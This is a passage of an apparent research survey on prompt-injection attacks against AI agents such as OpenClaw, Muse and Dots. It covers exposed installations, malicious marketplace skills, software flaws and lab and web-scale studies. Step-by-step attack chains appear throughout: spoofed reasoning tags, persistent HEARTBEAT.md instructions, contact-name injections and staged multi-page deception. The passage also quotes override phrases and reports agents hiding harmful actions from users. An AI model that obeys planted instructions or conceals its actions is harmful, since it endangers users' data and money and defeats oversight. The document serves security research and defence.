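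Some owners had connected their agents to the internet on purpose, while others may have thought a login protected theirs. An early version of OpenClaw could mistake traffic arriving through a proxy (an intermediate server) for traffic from the same machine and let it in without a password. Jamieson O'Reilly found the flaw and the project fixed it, according to HiddenLayer's 3 February report, *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026).

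Companies that scan the internet soon reported much larger counts. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported that the security company Bitsight had found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *ClawdGo* (2026), a paper on training agents to notice attacks, cites a Bitdefender report of 135,000.

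These counts are hard to compare. For example, Censys searched for pages titled with the program's two older names, so it would have missed any that already used the new one. As of 31 March, Censys could still confirm 63,070 live installations. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) presents this as a sharp fall from the February peak, but it is higher than most of the February figures above.

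The Gateway requires a password or token by default, so an exposed installation isn't necessarily open to attack. Two separate estimates suggest that about a third were vulnerable. McCauley and colleagues found that roughly a third of the servers they could date were running versions with a known flaw that let an attacker run commands. SecurityScorecard put the number vulnerable to remote code execution at 12,812, or 32% of its total, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*.

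SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches. These links are weak evidence of attacks on OpenClaw itself, since they don't show how the attackers got in.

### Malicious skills

A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches OpenClaw a new task. Users share skills on a public marketplace called ClawHub. The agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, unlike those in a poisoned tool description, so an attacker who gets a malicious skill installed has little need to trick the model.

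On 26 January, researchers showed how this could work with a proof of concept on the marketplace, then called ClawdHub. Their skill contained a hidden prompt that led to code running on the user's machine. They also used weaknesses in the marketplace's API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, according to MITRE.

Criminals were already doing the same thing. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills it found on ClawHub and identified 341 as malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 335 of these contained instructions for the user to install a fake prerequisite, which was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. The skills had ordinary names such as "youtube-summarize-pro". Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov did the analysis with help from an OpenClaw agent named Alex.

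By 16 February, Koi (2026) had found 824 malicious skills among the more than 10,700 on the marketplace. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but the marketplace had grown faster, so their share fell from about 12% to under 8%. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

Other companies got different results. Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that the Chinese security company Antiy traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, so a few attackers could be responsible for most of the malicious skills. None of these counts measures how many people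 installed them.

This campaign was in the wild from the start, unlike most of the attacks on Claude, Operator and Comet. It also used an old-fashioned technique. The fake prerequisite resembles the "Support Tool" that Rehberger offered Claude in 2024, and it could fool a person just as well as an agent.

### Flaws in the software

The best-known software flaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker take over a user's computer after a single click on a malicious link. MITRE lists it under 1 February, and McCauley and colleagues credit the security company Ethiack with disclosing it. The attack had several stages:

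1. The link opens a web page that makes the user's browser send requests to the Gateway on the same machine.
2. Those requests change OpenClaw's settings, including the one that makes it ask for confirmation.
3. The attacker escapes the sandbox, if there is one, and runs commands directly on the computer.

The whole sequence took milliseconds and didn't require persuading a model. Because the requests came from the user's own browser, even a Gateway that accepted only local connections could still be vulnerable. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. According to the *ClawdGo* reference list, it was fixed in version 2026.1.29, and the version number suggests that the fix came out a few days before the disclosure.

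A later flaw involved both the software and the model. OpenClaw's agent can change some of the program's settings, and a list of forbidden settings was supposed to block the dangerous ones. Developers maintained the list by hand, and the program gained new settings faster than they could be added to it. A hijacked model could therefore make lasting changes to how commands ran or where passwords went, according to the official advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. By May the documentation described the opposite approach, in which the agent may change only a short list of approved settings, so new settings are protected by default.

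### Injection through pages and messages

HiddenLayer's attack of 3 February used an ordinary request to summarise a web page. Jason Martin, who had made Claude wipe a container in 2024, was one of the four researchers. They proceeded as follows:

1. The page contains instructions inside tags that OpenClaw uses to mark the model's own reasoning, so they look like something the model has already thought.
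2. The model downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, and OpenClaw doesn't ask the user for approval.
3. The script adds instructions to a file called HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw includes this file in the system prompt of every new chat and tells the model to carry out its contents every 30 minutes.
4. From then on, the agent regularly visits the attacker's server, looks for new tasks, and performs them.

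HiddenLayer's researchers combined two earlier techniques in an attack on OpenClaw, which people were running on their real computers. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated an injection that survived in an application's memory, and in 2024, Rehberger had connected Claude's container to a command-and-control server. The HiddenLayer researchers used their attack to collect the user's passwords for other services, which OpenClaw kept in an unencrypted file.

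OpenClaw marked some outside text as untrusted before showing it to the model, but McCauley and colleagues found that it removed only exact copies of its own markers from that text. An attacker could write a slightly different closing marker, and the model would treat what followed as trusted. They also found a display error that made the settings page show the tool for fetching web pages as off when it was on.

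Kahadze's *OpenClaw at Work* describes a separate laboratory test in which a malicious page made the agent read local documents and send unauthorised messages. Neither report gives a success rate.

McCauley and colleagues also worried about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had over 1.5 million registered agents at the time. Each post is text from a stranger, and an effective prompt injection in a popular forum could reach many agents at once. It is uncertain how many, because the site couldn't verify that an account belonged to an agent.

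Later in the spring, the security company Imperva tested prompt injections in parts of a message that people rarely think of as text. It first hid an instruction in a picture, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did not follow. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* reports that the same kind of instruction worked when the researchers put it in the name of a WhatsApp contact.

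OpenClaw passed a shared contact to the model as a name and number between angle brackets. A contact's name can also contain angle brackets, so the researchers put a closing bracket in the name and followed it with a request to install a program. In the model's input, the request looked like part of the user's own message. The researchers used 65 spaces to push it out of the user's view, much as Invariant's padding had hidden stolen text in Cursor. The attack also worked through electronic business cards and the labels on shared locations.

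The attack works only if the user shares the contact with the agent, for instance to ask for more information about someone's business. Imperva suspects the picture failed because models have had much more training against hidden text in images. That would fit Ye and colleagues' view that models mainly resist attacks they recognise.

OpenClaw responded in version 2026.4.23 by moving these details out of the message and into a separate field labelled as untrusted. The model still reads the untrusted text, as it does with poisoned tool descriptions, but the change improved OpenClaw's defences against an attack that the project's rules might not have counted as a vulnerability.

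### The first papers

Academic papers followed quickly. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) appeared in February, within weeks of the first security reports. A trajectory is the complete record of what an agent read and did during a task. The researchers installed OpenClaw in its standard configuration with the Chinese model MiniMax M2.1. They turned questions from existing benchmarks into tasks, gave the agent a fixed set of tools, and examined the resulting trajectories.

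*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites the audit's finding that the agent resisted only 57% of the prompt injections. This result applies to one combination of model and software. OpenClaw lets users choose the model, and the project recommends against weaker ones because they are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

In April, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) partly separated the two by running 205 test cases with two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. With both models, OpenClaw was poor at stopping an attacker from gathering information about the system. It was also weak when it took in outside content and when it saved something for later. With Kimi, 6 of 28 attacks designed to evade defences succeeded (21%), and one method was to encode the injection in Base64.

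Weaknesses that persist when the model changes are probably partly due to the software. The two points also match HiddenLayer's attack, which entered through a web page and persisted in a saved file. But the evaluation found that OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini was relatively good at blocking code execution, which HiddenLayer had achieved with one web page. One likely reason for the difference is that HiddenLayer had tailored its injection to OpenClaw.

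Other researchers built defences. *ClawKeeper* (March 2026) adds protection through skills, plugins and a separate watcher. In one case study, it scanned a log of 228 events and found a message from the workplace app Feishu telling OpenClaw to forget its security restrictions and open a private key file. This type of scan runs after the events have happened, so it helps an administrator investigate an attack but does not stop it.

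*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) tests whether a model can read a session record, decide if the session was safe, and name what went wrong. To cover OpenClaw, the researchers had to add risk categories to an existing benchmark, including skipped approvals, one session contaminating another, and messages sent to the wrong place. Their threat model came from the product, so this research clearly followed the product by the definition used here.

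By May there was enough research on OpenClaw's security to survey. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) criticizes most studies for looking at a single kind of attack or one part of the system. Its list of relevant literature includes AgentDojo, which predates OpenClaw by more than a year.

### Muse and Dots

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Users connect it to their email, calendar and other accounts, and it works in the background on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta had used Muse internally since early 2026. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), which Meta published on launch day, describes the defences at length.

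Meta designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated compartment of the virtual machine and is never given the user's real passwords. A component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override, sits between the agent and the outside world. Separate classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs for injections. Sheasha expected Muse to keep making mistakes but hoped these measures would limit the damage. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, injections occasionally got past the guardrails in tests before the launch.

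Meta and OpenClaw differed most clearly in how they treated outside researchers. Meta offered up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection affecting a single user, whereas OpenClaw usually closed reports that showed only prompt injection.

Researchers found flaws in Muse almost at once. The first allowed malicious software already on a user's Mac to change a hidden setting in the Muse app and capture the token that controls the agent, without an injection. Patrick Wardle, who demonstrated the flaw on 21 September, used the token to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta fixed the app within a day. Muse was downloaded more than 2.5 million times in its first 13 days.

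Less than a week later, Meta strengthened its safety warning after news of another flaw. An outside researcher had reported through the bounty programme that an attacker could have got into a user's virtual machine, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Isolating the virtual machine from the user's own computer helps little in such a case, because the virtual machine holds data from all the connected accounts.

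An attack closer to those on OpenClaw came in November. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a chain of flaws, found by the security company NebuSec, that could let an attacker reach a user's private chats through one malicious web page.

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Each dot is an always-on agent that has its own computer and works through the apps the user connects. It can schedule meetings, arrange travel and do other tasks, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published the same day, lists a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, rules that users can write, and a separate check before a dot acts.

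That month OpenAI also published prompt injection results for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, but they cover only the model, not an agent that runs all day in someone's accounts. Outsiders have so far shown little about the security of Dots itself. Engadget's launch report, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026), carried the sceptical summary "Sure, seems safe", which isn't evidence about its security.

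### Research on a product anyone could inspect

The lack of a large laboratory did not slow research on OpenClaw. MITRE's four main findings all fall within ten days, and the first academic audit came out the same winter. But the project was already about two months old when the first of these appeared, so, as with MCP, its sudden popularity probably prompted the research more than its release did.

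OpenClaw affected the kind of research people did. In much of the early work on it, researchers scanned the internet for open control pages, checked a marketplace for malware and found ordinary bugs. Security companies already had the tools for this, and they had plenty to examine because OpenClaw's installations and skills were publicly visible. Nobody outside OpenAI could count Operator's servers or read its settings file. Academics also benefited, since they could install the real product, swap the model and keep every record.

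In October 2024, only a few people had tried to attack an agent with access to a whole computer. By January 2026, many companies sold products for securing agents and had a commercial reason to publish quickly about a famous agent like OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (2026) treats the agreement among five security organisations, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, as a sign that OpenClaw's problems lay in its design. The design probably was at fault, but the organisations were responding to many of the same incidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent discoveries would be.

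OpenClaw lacked testing before its release. Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked their own agents first and published some of the results, and Meta had used its agent internally for months and run a private bounty programme. Outsiders did most of OpenClaw's testing in public, while people were already using it and criminals were uploading skills.

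## How often attacks succeed and whether real attackers use them

The risk to someone using an agent depends on how often the agent encounters a prompt injection and how often it follows one. Researchers can measure compliance in the lab, but to estimate exposure they have to search for injections that other people have planted. By 2026 they had done both, and agents were still easy to hijack in many tests, but the injections researchers found on the public web were rare and mostly crude.

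### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan ran the competition, with $40,000 in prizes, and designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta.

In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a screen. Participants could write in only one place, which an outsider might plausibly control, such as a product review, a pull request or an advertisement on a web page. The harmful action always resembled the agent's ordinary work. For example, an attack on a coding agent that was supposed to fix a bug had to make it insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the program.

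To count as successful, most attacks had to pass two checks. A program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then checked that the agent's final answer did not reveal the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%, but it concealed the attack in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. It therefore took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times its success rate.

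Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts in the tool scenarios, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 succeeded more often in computer use than in tool use (16.2% compared with 8.9% for Gemini, and 1.1% compared with 0.6% for Opus). More capable models weren't reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

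These averages mostly measure how hard it is to find a working attack. An attacker who has found one can use it again. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. At least half of the attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on other models rarely worked on Opus 4.5, and none of those from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, did.

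One template told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one participant wrote all 63 successful versions. A few skilled people could therefore threaten many products.

The organisers made attacks easier by showing participants the conversation and asking vendors to turn off the filters that normally surround their models. Newer models have also done better in the vendors' own tests. But each attacker had only one turn, so they could not mislead the agent gradually.

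### Leading an agent astray in stages

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *WebTrap*, first released in May, studied that gradual approach. On a long task, an agent often gives up on an attacker's goal halfway through, or abandons the user's task in a way the user would notice. WebTrap spreads the attack over three pages:

1. The first page contains a navigation hint that seems to help with the user's task and sends the agent towards the second.
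2. The second page says that another job has to be done before the user's task can continue.
3. The third page tells the agent to carry out the attacker's goal and then go back to what it was doing.

The instructions on the first two pages aren't obviously harmful, so the agent has little reason to refuse them. By the third page, it has already followed two consistent instructions.

Liu and colleagues tested this attack on simulated websites with an agent running DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open model. In the longest tasks, the attack succeeded 66.67% of the time when the attacker's goal was on GitLab, a code-sharing site, and 77.78% when it was on a copy of Reddit. In a larger set of runs on these tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task 47.62% of the time, compared with 17.46% under the best earlier attack.

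Across both sites, the attack success rate rose with task length, from 54.76% on the shortest tasks to 71.43% on the longest. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent made-up histories of different lengths. With longer histories, the agent was more likely to continue along its current path and more often misjudged a correct path as mistaken.

The defences reduced attacks but could also stop the agent from completing the user's tasks. A warning in the system prompt reduced the attack success rate on GitLab to 29.17%, but the agent then completed 58.33% of the user's tasks instead of 75%. Filters that removed suspicious text reduced the attack success rate to 4.17%. In a second environment, where the agent worked through folders of files, the filters stopped the attack completely but also removed text the agent needed to navigate, so it completed none of the user's tasks.

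The percentages come from small tests, with 24 runs for the long GitLab tasks and 18 for Reddit. The researchers also simplified the harmful actions so that an agent would not seem safe just because it couldn't work the interface. The attacker must be able to write on three pages that the agent visits, which is realistic on a forum or in a shared code repository but much less so on a bank's website.

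In *Conartist*, published in November, Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw and a Reddit task from *RedTeamCUA*. In an early experiment, an agent wrote a script containing commands to delete files but refused to run it. The agent ran the script after the researchers put a false error in the application's log and described the same script in a README file as the necessary repair.

Conartist automates this kind of deception. A language model plants false information and revises it based on how the agent responds. The attack also exploits the agent's caution. In one case, an agent opened a link to check whether a security notice was genuine, but opening the link was the attack's goal. In another, the agent read a table of secret keys while investigating a supposed payment problem, and recognised the injection only afterwards.

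On OpenClaw, the researchers tried 576 combinations of user task and attacker goal, with up to three attempts at each:

| Model running OpenClaw | Best earlier attack | Conartist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 17.71% | 32.12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.28% | 22.92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.12% | 21.35% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.56% | 17.19% |

An attack that stated its goal in one instruction never worked on any of these models. On the Reddit task, where the agent used a screen, Conartist succeeded in 66.67% of 24 cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 16.67% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A filter that checked new screenshots gave Sonnet additional protection, but the filter often stopped legitimate work too, and the agent completed only 41.67% of the users' tasks.

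The success rates for OpenClaw come from an attacker who can practise on the same task and see how the agent reacts. Someone who plants text on a website usually can't do either, so Rong and colleagues also tested Conartist's learned strategies on user tasks that differed from the one it had practised on. The attack success rate was 3.65% with a changed goal and 2.78% with a randomly chosen task.

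This large drop helps explain why agents can be so vulnerable in studies even though not every malicious page is a serious threat. But some attackers can predict the task fairly well. A page of installation instructions mostly attracts agents that are trying to install something. The Reddit posts about a nonexistent refrigerator worked on Claude in the same way.

### Injections on the public web

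For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched for injections at 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and then reviewed the matches, because many came from articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, including some results from two services that scan the internet.

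In Common Crawl alone, 9,676 pages contained an injection, or about eight per million. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across one roughly every four months. Real agents don't choose pages at random, so this is only a guide to how rare such pages are.

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8%, or 220 injections, were in comments and similar posts by users. Brave's attack on Comet started with an injection in a user comment.

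The researchers sorted all 15,387 injections by their apparent purpose, and some had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
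| Extract secrets or system prompts | 13 | 10 |

The most common template told the model to return random numbers. A site owner might use this to spoil the data of a company that copies the site without permission. Other owners forbade AI training on their text, or added an instruction to an application form that would make an AI applicant reveal itself. These are all indirect prompt injections, but they mainly target companies that collect web pages or people who use AI where a site doesn't want it. A browser agent's user may get a useless answer, which is much less harmful than having their email stolen.

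Promotional injections are closer to an attack on users. A model that follows a page's instruction to write only positive reviews can mislead someone who wanted an honest comparison. There were also 157 injections with destructive commands, such as one to delete a database table. Many of these would have no effect on an agent without database access.

About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, information that a website sends with a page but that a browser doesn't display. An agent that works only from screenshots wouldn't see them.

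Khodayari and colleagues also checked earlier copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from about a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. That was around October 2024, when Anthropic released computer use. The injections on most of these pages therefore can't have been a response to the browser agents that companies launched in 2025.

### Most models ignored them

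To test whether the injections worked, the researchers chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each model four versions of every page. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

The format made a large difference. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, and 0.2% with the complete response from the website. Small models given plain text had the highest rate of any group, at 8%. Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a sentence was hidden, so the injection looks like part of the article. But the rates for the longer formats were low partly because many pages were too long for some models to process.

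In six trials, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway. *BrowseSafe++* later found the same problem on a larger scale.

A summarization test shows whether planted text changes a model's answer, but not whether the text would lead an agent to send an email or make a payment. Agents that do more than summarize might be easier or harder to mislead, depending on their tools and safeguards.

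The search was also biased towards crude injections. It looked for known English phrases in text, so it would have missed instructions in images or in most other languages. It also missed pages behind a login and injections that sites show only to AI agents. A careful attacker would avoid the phrases on the list. For example, the false log entry in the *Conartist* experiment contained a plausible error message, and a search for "ignore previous instructions" would not have found it. The count of 15,387 injections is therefore a minimum, and it is better evidence about obvious injections than about skilled attackers.

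### Pages with malicious instructions

Google published a similar search the same month, in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). It also used Common Crawl, which adds two to three billion pages in each monthly edition. Google looked for suspicious phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results, and then had people check them.

Google found many of the same things, including pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finished loading, and another tried to change visiting assistants' tone. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands to delete the files on a user's machine. It judged the deletion commands unlikely to succeed and thought most were experiments or pranks. It did not see much use of the more advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

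Google reported that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% in only three months, between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The figure measures planted text, not successful attacks. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because a hijacked agent can now do more for an attacker and AI has made attacks cheaper to produce.

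Unit 42 reached a more alarming conclusion a month earlier. In *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), it wrote that attackers were actively using web injections, and described 12 cases from its own monitoring.

The best evidence of criminal intent is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, all meant to make an AI system approve the page as an advertisement. The scam was real, but it targeted an advertising company's agent, and the people who stood to lose money were human shoppers who saw the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad-checking system in use.

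Other pages did target agents that could spend money. One contained instructions to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to make a donation, and a third to buy running shoes. A less threatening page, about accessibility settings, contained hidden text instructing agents to write the word "cabbage" five million times.

Of the injections Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, the most common aim, and 14.2% were meant to destroy data, the second most common. Unit 42 rated the attempts to destroy data as critical, but it bases its ratings on an attack's intended effect, not its actual effect. A hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database gets the highest rating even if no agent with a database ever reads it. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks.

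The two reports are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Google searched an archive of ordinary websites, while Unit 42 selected striking examples from a security company's monitoring. Both found people experimenting, and Unit 42 found at least one scammer who had put serious effort into an attack. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes more real-world evidence, which the security company Forcepoint published in the same week as Google's report.

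Attackers have also started trying to draw agents to their pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports on two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, the attackers disguised a payment scam as software documentation, and in the other they impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both groups manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their sites, and hid the instructions from human visitors. The average number of injections per million pages is therefore less reassuring, since an agent searching for that software could go straight to the attacker's site.

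### Recorded breaches and losses

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, listed plausible threats in its 2025 report on agentic security. By 2026 there were enough actual cases for a report listing recorded flaws and breaches. A recorded flaw hasn't necessarily been used in an attack, since researchers often report flaws before anyone exploits them.

Most recorded cases involve coding agents, even though coding had the lowest attack success rate of any setting in the 2026 competition. This is probably because coding agents run commands, install other people's software, and often have access to passwords and private code, so an attacker gains a lot from each success. Their flaws are also easier to report through the existing system for software vulnerabilities than a web page that fools a shopping agent. The number of recorded cases therefore depends partly on what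 people look for and record.

The web studies provide no comparable record for browser agents. Google, Unit 42, and Khodayari and colleagues do not identify any user who lost money or data because a web page hijacked their browser agent. They looked for planted text and could not follow what happened after an agent read it, so their methods were poorly suited to finding such a user. An agent's maker could check its logs for hijackings, and a bank might notice a resulting payment. The user might notice nothing if the agent also finished the task, as it did in almost half of the long *WebTrap* runs.

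## Comparing the cases by date, publication counts and influence

Outsiders attacked some of these products within two days of release but did not attack others for months. The table shows the number of days from each release to the first working injection that an outsider published. It leaves out the companies' own tests and ordinary software bugs. The last three columns show whether anyone had published the same mechanism, setting or consequence before the release.

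| Product | Released | First public attack | Days | Found by | Mechanism | Setting | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | 24 October 2024 | 2 | HiddenLayer, a security company | Yes | No | No |
| MCP | 25 November 2024 | 1 April 2025 | 127 | Invariant Labs, a security company | Yes | No | Partly |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | February 2025 | 21–36 | Johann Rehberger | Yes | Partly | Yes |
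| Comet | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | Brave, a rival browser company | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Atlas | 21 October 2025 | By 23 October 2025 | 0–2 | Social media users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | 26 January 2026 | 57–86 | Outside researchers | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The date for Atlas comes from Fortune (2025), which reported two days after the launch that people were sharing working injections on social media, including one that used the clipboard. Operator has a range because Rehberger published in February, about three weeks after he reported his attacks to OpenAI. OpenClaw also has a range because it grew out of a weekend project and had no launch day.

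This comparison omits ChatGPT agent and Claude for Chrome. Their makers published attack success rates at launch, and it is hard to say which outside attack on either agent came first. Chu's survey, which runs to April 2026, mentions ShadowPrompt, an attack on Claude's extension. The first public flaw in Muse was an ordinary bug, and Dots is only two months old.

In all six cases, someone had already published the way the attacker's text took control. The setting usually changed, and each new product let an old attack do more damage. Only Atlas launched after researchers had published all three parts, largely because Comet, a competitor's browser, had already been out for three months.

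Some ratings are judgement calls. Comet gets "partly" for its setting because Li and colleagues had already made Claude send email from a logged-in Gmail account, though not in a person's everyday browser. MCP gets "partly" for its consequence because an injection had exposed private code through a ChatGPT plugin, but nobody had used a tool description to steal the keys to other computers.

### Why the delays differ

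Much of the delay for Comet and Operator came after researchers had found the flaws. Brave found the Comet flaw 16 days after the browser's release and spent the next 26 days reporting it, retesting Perplexity's fixes and giving notice. Rehberger's exchange with OpenAI took three weeks, so he had working attacks on Operator within about 15 days of its launch. Chaikin and Sahib kept an attack on the Fellou browser private for longer, reporting it on 20 August 2025 and publishing it 62 days later, on 21 October.

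Martin and Rehberger published their attacks on Claude computer use almost at once. A private report would have given Anthropic little to patch. The company had already told developers that Claude might follow instructions it found on a page, and Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that the weakness was "a fundamental design problem".

If we count to the discovery instead, researchers found a vulnerability in each of the four products that operate a screen or browser within 16 days of launch. Restricted access made less difference than one might expect. According to Prompt Security's account of the early attacks, a researcher needed Anthropic's ready-made container and an API key to attack Claude. Operator cost $200 a month. Perplexity kept Comet behind a paid plan and a waiting list until 2 October 2025, according to PPC Land, but Brave still found a vulnerability in just over two weeks.

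MCP took far longer to attract security research, although its weakness was already known from ChatGPT's plugins. Researchers seem to have turned to it only once people were using it. Comet also had few users in July 2025, but each copy came with an agent that could reach any account its user was logged in to. MCP came with neither an agent nor access to accounts, so a researcher who wanted to attack it in December 2024 had to choose an application, install some servers and connect an account with valuable data. The attack would have exposed a flaw only in the researcher's own set-up, whereas by April 2025 the same demonstration was relevant to everyone who used Cursor.

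OpenClaw had access to messages from early on, but hardly anyone had heard of it. Brave, which was building a competitor to Comet, had a reason to examine that product. Nobody had a similar reason to examine OpenClaw, one developer's side project, until it became famous. Findings followed within days.

Six cases are too few to prove any of this. The table also lists only the first attack that people noticed, so finding a forgotten blog post from January 2025 could shorten MCP's measured delay considerably.

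### Counting the papers

The dates of first attacks are a poor guide to how much research followed. The largest count is in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They took 932 preprints from a database of attacks on language models and found at least one attack on a model in use, rather than on its training, in 863 of them.

| Half-year | Papers | Change | Releases covered here |
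|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 3 | – | ChatGPT plugins |
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 14 times as many | – |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | +76% | – |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | +62% | Claude computer use, MCP |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | +53% | Operator |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | −1% | Comet, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, Atlas, OpenClaw |
| January–10 April 2026 | 259 | +42% | – |

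The last row covers about 100 days, because Iyer and colleagues consulted the database on 10 April. At the same pace, a full half-year would have had about 470 papers.

These figures don't fit well with the idea that the launches set off the research. The count had already grown from 3 to 74 before anyone could use Claude's computer-use beta. Growth then slowed in each of the next two half-years and stopped in the second half of 2025, when companies released more of these agents than in any other period. Papers take months to write, so the jump in early 2026 may be a delayed response to those releases, but that is hard to test without specifying how long the delay should be.

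The database itself may also account for part of the jump. It belongs to Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, and has no published rules for which papers it includes. Of the 305 papers it held from early 2026, 46 (15%) contained no attack of the kind Iyer and colleagues were looking for, compared with under 4% of the older papers. This suggests that Promptfoo had begun to collect more broadly. Promptfoo also adds papers late, so the figures for recent months may still rise. One entry, *Hybrid Agent Prompt Injection* (Promptfoo, 2025), covers a paper from May 2025 that the company did not analyse until that December.

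The corpus is also incomplete. Iyer and colleagues checked it against a separate survey of agent security, which cited 26 attack papers that belonged in the corpus. Only 8 of them were there. The corpus also excludes blog posts, where most of the first attacks in the table of launches appeared.

### What the papers attacked

The mix of attacks is better evidence than the total. To measure the mix, Iyer and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro list every attack named in each paper, including attacks the paper only cited. This gave 6,366 mentions. Many were different names for the same attack, and one well-known method had 29 names. Merging these left 2,521 distinct attacks, most of which the model then sorted into categories.

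Each attack category falls under one of four targets. The two largest are safety training, where an attack succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and system and tool hijacking, where it succeeds when the model takes an action, such as calling a tool or changing a file. A web page that makes an agent delete emails is an example of hijacking. The other two targets are stealing information and disrupting the service.

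| Target | Late 2023 | Early 2026 |
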